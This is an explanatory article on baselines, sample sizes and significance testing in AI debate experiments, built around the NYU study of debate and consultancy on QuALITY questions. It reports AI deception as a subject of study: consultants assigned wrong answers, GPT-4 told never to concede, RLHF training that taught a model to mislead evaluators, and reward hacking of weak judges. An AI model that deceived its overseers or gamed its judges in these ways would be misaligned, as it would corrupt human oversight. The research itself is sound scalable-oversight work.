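# Baselines, sample sizes and effect-size reporting in AI debate experiments

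## How a debate experiment is run and scored

An AI debate experiment tests whether a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, can find the right answer to a hard question by watching two better-informed experts argue for opposing answers. Researchers measure how often judges pick the right answer, then compare that accuracy with accuracy under another arrangement, usually one in which the judge hears from a single expert or from nobody. The apparent gain from debate depends heavily on the arrangement chosen for comparison, and it is more trustworthy when each accuracy figure is based on more judgments.

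Researchers are interested in debate because of a problem in training AI. Developers commonly have people or other models rate a model's outputs, then adjust the model to earn higher ratings. This works as long as the rater can tell good outputs from bad ones. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate*. They pointed out that a person can demonstrate some tasks and at least grade others, but that some answers have flaws too subtle for the person to notice without help. They suggested training a second system to point out the flaws and letting the first system reply, since the criticism may itself be mistaken.

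Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali. Bali is ahead because it sounds warmer, until the first agent mentions that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second agent answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees a single line of argument rather than a survey of all possible destinations, and each side pushes that argument toward a point where the other has no reply. Debate relies on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question, which is the reason for the experiments.

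*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training in which a language model acts as the judge and its verdicts supply the reward. The model in training learns to exploit the judge's systematic errors, which researchers call reward hacking, and the problem gets worse when the judge is the weaker model. A developer who uses last year's model to grade next year's already faces this problem. Computer programs can help check code and mathematics, but they help much less with creative writing or the design of scientific experiments. For those tasks, developers rely on ratings from experts and models, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The general problem is usually called scalable oversight.

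### One session, from question to verdict

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports on debates held at New York University with people in every role, and includes several full transcripts. One debate concerns "The Cool War", a science-fiction story about a Russian spy named Pashkov. Both debaters could read the story, but the judge had not read it and could see only the parts that the debaters quoted.

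The question was why Pashkov sold small arms to the Cubans. Answer A was that he wanted to use them as a scapegoat for his own plans, and answer B was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge started at 50% for each.

The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. Each had 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verbatim quotation, and the software highlighted the quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. Debater A quoted a passage in which two Cuban agents, arrested after a weapons cache was found, complain that "a fat little Russian" framed them. Debater B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side favours any disturbance close to the United States. The judge moved to 70% for B, mistakenly believing that A's evidence had not mentioned arms, and then questioned both sides, asking whether the fat little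 Russian was Pashkov and whether B could supply the whole conversation.

A answered with a line in which Pashkov calls himself short and fat. B offered more of the arms sale. The judge admitted the earlier misreading and moved to 60% for A. In the last round, A pointed out that B's conversation takes place before the arrests, and quoted Pashkov leaving an invoice he had taken from the Cubans in a stolen car, where the authorities would find it. B, still trying to supply the full conversation, quoted Pashkov pocketing that invoice, which helped A's case. The judge ended the session at 99% for A, the correct answer.

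Michael and colleagues picked this transcript by hand, so it illustrates the procedure well but is a poor guide to how debates usually go. They scored the judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each decision to continue. By this report's calculation, the judge would have scored −1.74 by stopping after the opening statements, with 30% on A, and scored −0.01 by ending at 99%, both before any deduction for length. The rule rewards honest probabilities and discourages judges from prolonging a debate until the debaters have quoted much of the story. Judge accuracy, the headline measure, counts 99% and 55% on the right answer equally as correct.

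Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) changed the format in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used language models as the expert debaters, who wrote simultaneously for three rounds with a cap of 150 words per argument. In the standard version, the judge only reads the finished transcript. When the judge was a model, they ran each verdict twice with the debaters in swapped order, because model judges tend to favour whichever debater appears in a particular position. In both studies, unlike in the 2018 proposal, the experimenters tell each debater which answer to defend. This guarantees a correct side and an incorrect side in every session, but it also means that half the arguments are for an answer the debater may not believe.

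### The hidden-text task

The Pashkov session is an example of a hidden-text task, in which the experts can read the source and the judge can't. Researchers can use two people of similar ability as expert and judge, rather than having to find a physicist and a layperson, because the expert only needs to have read the story.

Most early experiments took their stories and questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset built on 381 articles, mostly science fiction from Project Gutenberg, along with magazine pieces and other nonfiction. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Hired writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, read each text in full and wrote multiple-choice questions with four options. Separate readers then answered the questions without a time limit, and Pang and colleagues dropped any question that most of those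 readers found ambiguous or unanswerable. Another five people per question got 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more seconds to answer. If most of them answered incorrectly, the question went into a subset called HARD, which holds 3,360 of the 6,737 questions.

Debate researchers like the HARD subset because a single well-chosen quotation is less likely to settle a question. The NYU team kept only the HARD questions that the untimed readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context. They also used only fiction, because a judge is unlikely to be able to answer questions about an invented story from general knowledge.

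A debate needs two answers, but each QuALITY question has four, so experimenters must choose which wrong answer to pair with the correct one. The NYU team and Khan and colleagues both used the best distractor, the wrong option that untimed readers had named as most tempting. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, instead used a random wrong answer. Guessing gives 50% accuracy in both designs, but a random wrong answer will often be easier to recognize as wrong, so accuracies from the two designs are not directly comparable, even on the same stories.

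A more basic limitation is that hiding the text reproduces only one way of knowing more than the judge. A future system may instead be better at mathematics or at reasoning generally, and then no quotation will close the gap. Kenton and colleagues make this objection in their 2024 paper and add tasks on which the judge and experts see the same material.

### What the score is compared with

Debate experiments commonly use three comparison conditions. In direct answering, also called the naive baseline or direct QA, the judge sees the question and the two answers and chooses without expert help. When the judge is a language model, this condition also tests whether the model learned the story from its training data.

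In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer. The experimenters assign that answer, and it is wrong half the time. The judge can question the consultant but hears from no opponent. The NYU team designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, where a model has learned to sound right whether or not it is. They doubled the consultant's character limits so that the judge would have as much to read per round as in a debate.

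The expert ceiling is the accuracy of someone who has the full information that the judge lacks. Researchers can measure it for a model judge by giving the model the full text. For human judges, Khan and colleagues used a figure from the dataset, in which fresh readers with the whole text had reached 89% accuracy on HARD questions. They expected the ceiling to be higher on their own questions, which were more strictly filtered.

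A gain is a difference between two conditions, so one debate score can yield several gains. In a hypothetical experiment, judges get 55% of questions right unaided, 70% with a consultant and 80% after a debate, while people who have read the text get 90%. Debate's gain is 25 points over direct answering and 10 over consultancy. Its score is also 10 points below the readers' 90% ceiling, and it closes 71% of the gap between unaided judges and readers. All these figures are correct, but a paper's abstract may have room for only one or two.

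### How precise the score is

Suppose the 80% came from 80 correct verdicts out of 100. A different hundred questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different share. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation, and for a proportion p from n independent judgments it is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For an accuracy of 80% on a sample of 100, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 72% to 88%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives these formulas for tests of language models, and they apply unchanged to judges.

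The 95% means that if researchers repeated the study many times and every assumption held, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true accuracy. It does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this among 25 common misreadings.

In small samples, the simple formula's 95% intervals also miss the true value slightly too often. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that with 100 questions the intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend several alternatives, including the Wilson interval, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends for right-or-wrong data. For 80 out of 100, the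 Wilson interval is 71% to 87%, which is close to the simple interval. The difference is larger with fewer cases. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a rate of 88% on 30 cases, where the simple interval is 76% to nearly 100% and the Wilson interval is 72% to 96%.

A gain has two uncertain numbers in it. For independent groups, the standard error of the difference is

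√(SE₁² + SE₂²),

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two proportions. Put the 80 out of 100 for debate beside 70 out of 100 for consultancy. The standard errors are 4.0 and 4.6 points, and the difference has a standard error of 6.1. The gain is therefore 10 points with an interval from about −2 to 22. Debate may have helped a great deal or not at all.

The p-value for this comparison is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if there were truly no difference and all the other assumptions held. Here the gain is 1.64 standard errors from zero, which gives p ≈ 0.10. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is at or below 0.05, which for a test built on the same formula happens when the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. A p-value of 0.10 does not mean that there is a 10% chance debate has no effect, or show that it has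 none. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found such misreadings in every group, even people who teach research methods.

Comparing the two separate intervals by eye can also mislead, so the comparison should rest on the interval around the difference. If the sample doubled to 200 judgments per condition and the shares stayed the same, the separate intervals would be roughly 74% to 86% and 64% to 76%. They would still overlap, yet the difference would have p ≈ 0.02.

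The calculations so far treat every judgment as independent, which is seldom true in debate experiments. Dependence can sometimes make the estimate more precise. When both conditions use the same questions, analysts can subtract one condition's score from the other's on each question, which removes the effect of shared difficulty. In the 100-question example, a correlation of 0.5 between scores in the two conditions would reduce the standard error from 6.1 to 4.3 points and narrow the interval to about 1.5 to 18.5 points.

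Clustering makes a sample less informative than its size suggests, because answers to several questions about one story, or many verdicts from one judge, tend to be right or wrong together. On two reading-comprehension tests, Miller found that standard errors corrected for clustering were 1.1 and 3 times the naive ones. Understating the standard error by a factor of three is equivalent to claiming a sample nine times as large as one has.

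Statistical power is the probability that a study will produce a significant result if a difference of a given size really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With 100 independent judgments per condition and true accuracies of 80% and 70%, power is about 38%. The minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a study of this size would detect 80% of the time, is about 17 points. Detecting a 10-point difference with 80% power would take around 290 judgments per condition. If two teams each ran the 100-judgment study on a real 10-point gain, nearly half the time only one would report a significant result, and readers would probably think the two papers conflict.

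## A consultant who is wrong half the time (NYU, 2023)

Michael and colleagues reported the first gain from debate on a realistic task. Human judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies. Two 2022 experiments, also on QuALITY questions, had found no significant benefit from debates of one or two turns. Judges in those experiments could skim the story for 90 seconds, and the NYU team thinks they may have learned enough from skimming to pay the debaters little attention.

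The 10-point gain is relative to a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges would probably have scored higher with a more reliable consultant, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of how much higher.

### The four conditions

Nineteen people took part as both experts and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. All the judges were human, while the experts were either people or a version of GPT-4 with a context window long enough for the whole story. The researchers gave GPT-4 the rules, two example sessions with their stories, and an instruction never to concede its assigned answer.

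With the doubled limits, a consultant could write up to 1,500 characters per turn, of which up to 500 could be quotation. The judge saw both answers and knew which one the consultant was defending, but didn't know whether it was correct. A consultant who refused to answer questions would have looked dishonest, so anyone assigned the wrong answer had to argue for it.

The participants met regularly to discuss sessions that had gone wrong and trade advice. Dishonest consultants could say that the story contained no evidence for the other answer. Judges could describe the rival version of events to the consultant and ask for quotations that disproved it, or ask for the text around a quotation they had already seen.

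| Condition | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round (limit 500 characters) | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

The difference between the two human conditions only just reached statistical significance. The AI conditions did not differ significantly from each other or from either human condition. Michael and colleagues estimated the expert ceiling at about 92.5% by asking debaters whether the official answer was correct.

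Judges of human consultancies read more quotation per round, over more rounds, and still did worse than judges of human debates. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim in a debate gains credibility when the opponent fails to refute it, whereas a consultant has to support everything with evidence. A judge who reported 50% at the outset and stopped would have scored −1, which is better than the average score in every condition except human debate. Judges can be 74% accurate and still score this poorly because the scoring rule subtracts points for each extra round and heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

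Judges of human consultancies most often went wrong because they failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which happened in 52% of mistaken verdicts. One such question asked why Pashkov sold arms to the Cubans. A consultant assigned the wrong answer opened with much the same case as the losing debater. With no opponent to bring up the planted invoice, the judge got the question wrong.

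### Why half the time

For their worst case, Michael and colleagues had in mind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training a model on people's ratings. A consultant assigned the wrong answer deliberately argues for something false, which a model trained with RLHF might learn to do by accident. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk given a year later, Michael (2024) called consultancy "the stand in for RLHF".

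A later experiment on the same kind of question supports the worry about RLHF. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to imitate the answers and arguments from the NYU study, then trained it further to score highly with a reward model, a second model that imitates human verdicts. Thirty-five evaluators judged its answers to two-option QuALITY questions and had access to the passage for three minutes.

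The extra training barely changed how often the model was right. But on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0% of its answers before and 65.1% after. Training with a different reward model, which Wen and colleagues built from general preferences between chatbot answers, raised the rate from 46.7% to 70.2%. NYU's dishonest human consultants, described as a worst case for RLHF, deceived their judges 40% of the time, so RLHF may do worse than that. The comparison is loose, since the evaluators had little time and the figures cover only questions that were hard for the model.

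These results support including a consultant who argues persuasively for wrong answers, but they don't show that the consultant should be wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with RLHF may be right more than half the time. They chose an even split to make consultancy comparable to debate, where the two answers are equally likely to be correct before anyone speaks. Guessing therefore gives 50% accuracy in both.

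An even split is also the hardest case for judges who know the consultant's record but ignore the arguments, because it is the only one in which they can do no better than 50%. A consultant known to be wrong every time would be as useful as one who was always right, because the judge could pick the other answer.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) give a statistical reason for an even split: it provides equal power to study cases where the adviser is right and cases where it is wrong. Suppose a researcher runs 100 consultancies with an adviser who is right 90% of the time. Judges face a wrong answer in only 10 of them. If judges reject the wrong answer 60% of the time, the standard error on that rate is about 15 percentage points. With an even split, there are 50 such cases and the standard error is about 7 points.

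Recchia and colleagues also note that people who consult a real system usually know that it tends to be right, which may make them slow to notice when it is wrong. The even split leaves this out, because judges who know that the consultant is as likely to be wrong as right have no reason to defer in this way.

### How accuracy depends on the consultant's record

Let q be the share of questions on which the consultant argues for the right answer. Let a be the judge's accuracy on those questions, and b the judge's accuracy on the questions where the consultant argues for the wrong answer. The judge's overall accuracy is

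C(q) = q·a + (1 − q)·b.

A judge who always accepts the consultant's answer has a = 1 and b = 0, which gives C(q) = q. Without checking anything, this judge scores 50% with the NYU consultant and 95% with a consultant who is right 95% of the time. A judge who ignores the consultant and tosses a coin has a = b = 0.5 and scores 50% for any q.

Medical researchers use the same formula for diagnostic tests, with the share of patients who have the disease in place of q. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, give the example of an exercise test for heart disease that detects about 60% of sick patients and clears about 91% of healthy ones. The test's overall accuracy is 89% in a group where 5% have the disease, and 63% in a group where 90% do. When half are sick, overall accuracy is the average of the two rates. Grunau and Linn warn that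 researchers choose how many sick people to include in a study, so the study's overall accuracy may not apply to other patients.

For the NYU consultancies, b is about 60%, since dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. Overall accuracy was 74% with q at one half, so

0.74 = 0.5·a + 0.5 × 0.60,

which gives a = 0.88. This 88% is a recalculation, and it assumes that the consultancies divided evenly between right and wrong answers. To find the q at which consultancy would match debate, set C(q) to 0.84:

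0.84 = 0.88q + 0.60(1 − q), so q = 0.24/0.28 ≈ 0.86.

Given these figures, the 10-point gain would disappear if the consultant were right in about 86% of cases. The table shows recalculated accuracies for several values of q.

| How often the consultant is right | NYU judge (a = 88%, b = 60%) | Judge who accepts every answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 50% |
| 70% | 80% | 70% |
| 83% | 83% | 83% |
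| 86% | 84% | 86% |
| 95% | 87% | 95% |

The 86% is rough because the estimate of a comes from about half of the 96 human consultancies. If the true value of a were below 84%, no consultant would be reliable enough to close the gap. Debate's 84% doesn't depend on q, because every debate has one expert on each side.

When the consultant is right more than about 83% of the time, the NYU judge is less accurate than someone who accepts every answer. The judge still rejects 60% of the wrong answers, but it also rejects 12% of the right ones, and above that threshold it rejects more right answers than wrong ones. When the consultant is right often enough for consultancy to match debate, accepting every answer would be more accurate than either.

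That is closer to a case for the even split than against it. A rater who approves everything rewards a model in training equally for true and false answers, however high the rater's accuracy. With an even split, that rater scores 50%, the same as chance.

The NYU judges accepted about 88% of right answers from human consultants and 40% of wrong ones, a difference of 48 points. In the human debates, the right answer won 84% of the time and the wrong one 16%, a difference of 68 points. These recalculated differences suggest that debate would give a clearer training signal than consultancy, and they don't depend directly on how often the model being trained is right. The judges' 74% accuracy with consultants is a poor guide to how often someone who consults a fairly reliable model will end up with the right answer. To estimate that rate, experimenters can use open consultancy, in which the consultant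 chooses which answer to defend.

### What happens when judges expect the consultant to be right

The calculation above changes q while holding a at 88% and b at 60%. In practice, people who know an adviser is reliable tend to check it less. They would accept more of its right answers, raising a, and more of its wrong ones, lowering b.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, varied an adviser's reliability directly. They asked 193 people to choose uncrewed vehicles for a series of missions with the help of an automated recommender, which was reliable in 65% of cases for some participants and 90% for others. Participants with the more reliable recommender trusted it more, decided faster and made more accurate decisions overall. But Gegoff and colleagues also associate high reliability with misuse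 (accepting incorrect advice), which more detailed explanations of the recommendations did not reduce. With the less reliable recommender, the problem was that people rejected good advice, and more detailed explanations helped.

The first study by Recchia and colleagues is closer to a consultancy. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could talk to a language model, which the researchers told them was right most of the time but not always. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's initial answer was right on exactly three of the four. Participants got 71% correct, below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the initial answer.

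The judges gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's initial answer was wrong. That makes b about 38% and a about 82%, both recalculated. The 38% overstates the judges' ability to reject a wrong answer, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Half the judges had also read short arguments for both answers beforehand, and they did better than the others when the model was wrong.

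With the NYU values of a and b, a consultant who is right 75% of the time would give 81% accuracy, 10 points more than these participants achieved. Trust is unlikely to be the only reason for the difference. The subject matter was more technical, participants spent only about seven minutes on each question, and they had no verified quotations.

A more reliable consultant also tends to make its remaining mistakes on harder questions, where the judge is weaker too. In a fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), baseline raters were right on 71.3% of the items that a model judged correctly, but only 61.5% of those it got wrong. If b is 60% on randomly chosen questions, it will probably be lower on the questions that a capable model gets wrong. The NYU design avoids this problem because the experimenters assign the wrong answer at random, so the consultant is just as likely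 to defend it on an easy question as on a hard one.

Doctors call a similar problem the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that when a test developed where a disease is common is used where it is rare, it typically detects a smaller share of cases and clears a larger share of healthy people. The two rates in the formula change with the population, so replacing q alone gives the wrong answer.

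AI assistance doesn't always lower people's accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. In the fact-checking experiment, showing raters only the evidence that the model had gathered raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model was right, and left it about the same where the model was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 122 questions about which the AI was unsure, where one form of assistance raised human accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right, with no significant change when it was wrong. The effect of advice seems to depend on how the adviser presents its case as well as on how often it is right.

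Suppose the consultant is right 86% of the time and judges, trusting it more, accept 95% of its right answers and reject only 30% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is 0.86 × 0.95 + 0.14 × 0.30, or about 86%, slightly better than the 84% they would have scored with a and b at the NYU values. But they now accept a wrong answer in nearly 10% of all cases, up from under 6%. Because overall accuracy can improve while judges get worse at catching mistakes, an experiment that uses a reliable consultant needs to report a and b separately.

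### GPT-4 was a poor liar

With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the correct one (74%).

Michael and colleagues think the judges often caught GPT-4 in a clumsy lie, or got it to supply a good argument for the other side. Either was a strong sign that it had been assigned the wrong answer. Participants shared ways to provoke this, such as asking for a summary of the whole story or asking about the other answer. They also learned to be suspicious when the quotations had little to do with the argument around them.

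An honest GPT-4 consultant could not show that it was honest so easily, because a judge who found no lie could not tell whether the consultant was honest or had not slipped up yet. GPT-4 also gave the judge little evidence to help decide. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human consultants did, and 26% of the text it quoted was repeated, compared with 2% for humans.

With a = 74% and b = 87%, the judge's accuracy under the formula falls as the consultant becomes more reliable, reaching 74% with a consultant who is always right. But a judge who knew that the consultant was always right would not reject a quarter of its answers. The judges' suspicion made sense only because they knew that half the consultants were arguing for the wrong answer. This is another reason to doubt that a and b would stay fixed if the consultant became more reliable.

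The reversal probably reflects the limitations of one model in 2023. Michael and colleagues suggest that training GPT-4 to be helpful and honest may have made it a weak deceiver, and that they may not have worked hard enough on its instructions. A year later, Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and were less accurate as a result. Wen and colleagues trained a model that became better at defending wrong answers, even though no one had instructed it to deceive.

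The NYU team also compared GPT-4 with more skilled human experts. Using humans instead of GPT-4 raised judge accuracy in debate from 78% to 84%, but lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%. The team took this as evidence that debate should improve as AI systems become more capable, while consultancy gets worse. The differences were not statistically significant, and the fall in consultancy also depends on consultants being right half the time. Human consultants were more convincing than GPT-4 whichever side they argued, raising judge accuracy by about 14 points when they were right and lowering it by about 27 when they were wrong. If accuracy is recalculated with a and b held fixed, more skilled consultants would make judges more accurate once consultants are right more than about 66% of the time.

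## The sample behind the NYU result (2023)

The last section treated 84% and 74% as exact, but these figures come from 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies, so the 10-point gain is uncertain by roughly 10 points in either direction. Michael and colleagues reported p = 0.04 for the difference, which assumes that the sessions were independent. Even under that assumption, one different verdict could have raised the p-value above the usual 0.05 threshold.

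### Who judged what, and when

The full dataset has 413 sessions. Humans took the expert roles in 250 of them, and GPT-4 did in the remaining 87 debates and 76 consultancies. For each story, the team picked a few of the 19 participants to read it, usually two or three, and had the others judge. Because reading takes time, the team ran several sessions on each story, on average 2.9 human debates and 1.9 human consultancies. They also ran some questions more than once, originally to see how much the outcome varied within a question. The published averages work out to about 107 questions on 54 stories for the human debates, and about 61 questions on 51 stories for the human consultancies.

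No participant judged two questions about the same story, so no one carried knowledge of a plot between sessions. This rule also meant that no judge saw the same question under both conditions, which rules out a paired comparison within judges.

Data collection ran from February to August 2023. The team developed the consultancy condition only in June, so all the consultancies took place late in the study, and added GPT-4 in July. Participants joined and left over those months, and some worked much faster than others. As a result, the mix of people who judged consultancies differed slightly from the mix who judged debates.

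The timing could bias the comparison in either direction. By the summer, the judges had months of practice at weighing quotations from stories they hadn't read. This should have helped them in consultancies, and they lacked it in the earliest debates. But that practice came from judging debates, and they were still learning how to question a lone consultant. Randomly assigning each session to a condition from the first day would have removed the problem. Comparing only the sessions from June onward would partly fix it but exclude many debates.

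### Recalculating p = 0.04

Michael and colleagues give rounded percentages rather than counts, so anyone recalculating their results must first work out the counts. An accuracy of 74% in 96 consultancies can only mean 71 correct verdicts. An accuracy of 84% in 154 debates could mean 129 or 130, but only 130 reproduces the reported p-value.

The paper's breakdown of judges' mistakes agrees with these counts. In the debates, each category's share of the mistakes matches a whole number out of 24 (46% is 11 of 24, and 38% is 9 of 24). In the consultancies, each share matches a whole number out of 25 (52% is 13 of 25). This implies 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies, leaving 130 and 71 correct. However, an appendix table lists 155 human debates instead of 154. Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) deposited the session data in the university's public archive, and a direct count could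 show which number is right.

The test of two proportions assumes equal true accuracies, so it pools all 250 sessions, of which judges got 201 right, or 80.4%:

z = (0.844 − 0.740) / √(0.804 × 0.196 × (1/154 + 1/96)) = 2.03,

which gives p = 0.043. Small changes to the data or the method move this figure across the threshold, as the recalculated values below show.

| Version of the test | p |
|---|---|
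| 130 of 154 against 71 of 96, as reconstructed | 0.043 |
| One debate verdict changed from right to wrong | 0.059 |
| One debate verdict changed from wrong to right | 0.030 |
| One consultancy verdict changed from wrong to right | 0.066 |
| With a continuity correction | 0.063 |
| With a separate standard error for each condition | 0.051 |

The continuity correction shrinks the gap slightly to account for using a smooth normal curve to approximate whole-number counts. Statisticians disagree about whether to use it, since it tends to make the test too conservative. No version of the test is the single right one, and the results differ by much less than the uncertainty in the data. A reader who treats 0.043 as a finding and 0.063 as a failure is reading too much into both.

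The 95% interval for the gain is more informative, and the simple formula puts it at almost exactly 0 to 21 points. Bowyer and colleagues found that this formula, like the one for a single accuracy, gives intervals that are too narrow in small samples. They mention an alternative by Newcombe that combines the two groups' Wilson intervals, which here gives 0.3 to 21.2 points. They prefer a Bayesian calculation, which treats every possible accuracy as equally likely before updating on the data. Unlike a p-value, it gives the probability that debate is the more accurate condition, which is about 98% for these counts. All three calculations assume that the sessions are independent.

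Zero falls just inside or just outside the interval depending on which interval is used, but all of them give a similar range for the size of the gain. Debate might be barely better than consultancy, or it might remove most of a consultancy judge's errors.

The four conditions also make six possible pairs, and testing all six raises the chance of finding a p-value below 0.05 by luck. The crudest correction for multiple comparisons divides the threshold by the number of tests, which would require p below about 0.008. That is too strict here, because the paper's headline result rests on only one pair, human debate against human consultancy. But the result is so close to the 0.05 threshold that it would lose significance under even a mild correction.

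The NYU team was careful by the standards of the field. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics. Michael and colleagues reported a statistical test, said in a footnote that its independence assumption was not strictly true, and added an appendix of checks.

### Clustering and the design effect

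Independence fails in several ways at once. Some judges are better than others, some stories are harder to follow, and some questions turn on a badly worded answer. Survey statisticians summarize the cost of such clustering with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of verdicts per cluster and ρ (the intraclass correlation) measures how alike verdicts in the same cluster are. The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. If ρ is 0, the factor is 1 and nothing changes. If ρ is 1, every verdict in a cluster is the same, the factor is m, and each cluster is worth one observation.

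If all 19 participants judged equally often, each judged about 8.1 of the 154 debates. Assuming ρ is 0.05, the design effect is then 1 + 7.1 × 0.05 = 1.36. The 154 debates provide as much information as about 114 independent ones, and the standard error on debate accuracy rises from 2.9 points to 3.4. Grouping by story has a smaller effect because there are only 2.9 debates per story, which gives a design effect of 1.09 with the same ρ.

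Some judges saw more debates than others. The two most accurate judges handled 36 of the human debates between them and got them all right. Large clusters reduce the effective sample size more than small ones do, so clustering by judge reduces it by more than the average cluster size suggests.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the formula against real evaluations of language models. One was a mathematics test in which each template generates many near-copies of a problem. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points on 100 problems drawn from 100 templates, and 9.2 points on 10 variants from each of 10 templates. The formula predicted a 2.8-fold increase, but the increase measured on held-out data was 3.5-fold. The prediction was too low because the formula ignores that drawing 100 templates uses up a good part of a limited pool, which makes the 100-template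 score unusually stable.

Verdicts in a debate experiment are unlikely to be as alike as results on near-copies of one problem, where ρ was 0.74. Qiu's other main test, which grouped programming tasks by software project, may be a closer parallel. Its ρ was only about 0.04, yet 40 tasks from two projects still gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Even a small ρ reduces the effective sample size noticeably when clusters are big, and judges are by far the biggest clusters in the NYU data.

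Analysts can correct for clustering after the fact with the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends, which account for how often verdicts in the same cluster err in the same direction. But the correction relies on the clusters in the sample to estimate variation between clusters, and 19 judges are not many. When Qiu resampled whole clusters, a method with the same purpose, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time with 10 templates and 53% with two software projects. Bowyer and colleagues also found clustered standard errors unreliable in small samples. In their simulations, only a Bayesian model with the clusters built in remained reliable. Qiu proposes estimating ρ from earlier results on similar material, and the archived NYU sessions could serve that purpose for later debate experiments.

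### Which differences between judges matter

The design effect applies to a single accuracy, but the headline gain is the difference between two, so some of the variation between judges cancels. A judge's accuracy in debates can be modeled as the overall debate average, plus the judge's general skill, plus a knack for judging debates. Accuracy in consultancies includes the same general skill, plus a separate knack for questioning consultants.

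A judge who reads closely and remembers quotations will do well in both debates and consultancies. If that person judges 10% of each, the skill raises both averages by the same amount and doesn't change the difference between them. Skill at cross-examining a lone consultant raises only the consultancy average, so it reduces the measured gain from debate. A different group of 19 people would have a different mix of skills that help in only one condition, and would produce a different gain.

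Suppose the judges split the sessions in each condition equally and their true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 8 points. If all of that variation is general skill, the standard error of the gain is about 5.2 points, slightly smaller than the 5.3 from treating sessions as independent. If all of it is specific to one condition, the standard error is about 5.9 points, the 95% interval runs from −1 to 22 points, and p is about 0.07.

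Differences in judges' skill also fail to cancel out when a judge does more of one condition than the other, as happened at NYU. The two judges with perfect records handled 23% of the human debates. The remaining judges were right in 94 of 118 debates, or 80%. If those two also judged 23% of the consultancies, their general skill cancels out. If they judged few consultancies, part of the 10-point gain comes from their skill rather than from debate. It would be unfair to quote 80% as the real figure, because removing the best performers after seeing the scores lowers the average. But the example shows that the measured gain can depend heavily on which judges were available in which month.

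### The team's own checks

Michael and colleagues ran two checks, one for stories and questions and another for judges.

To test whether the choice of story largely decided the outcome, the NYU researchers compared the variance of verdicts across a whole condition with the average variance within a story and within a question. If it did, verdicts on the same story would agree, and the variance within stories would be much lower than the overall variance.

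| Condition | Overall variance | Within stories | Within questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Human consultancy | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| AI debate | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| AI consultancy | 0.16 | 0.21 | – |

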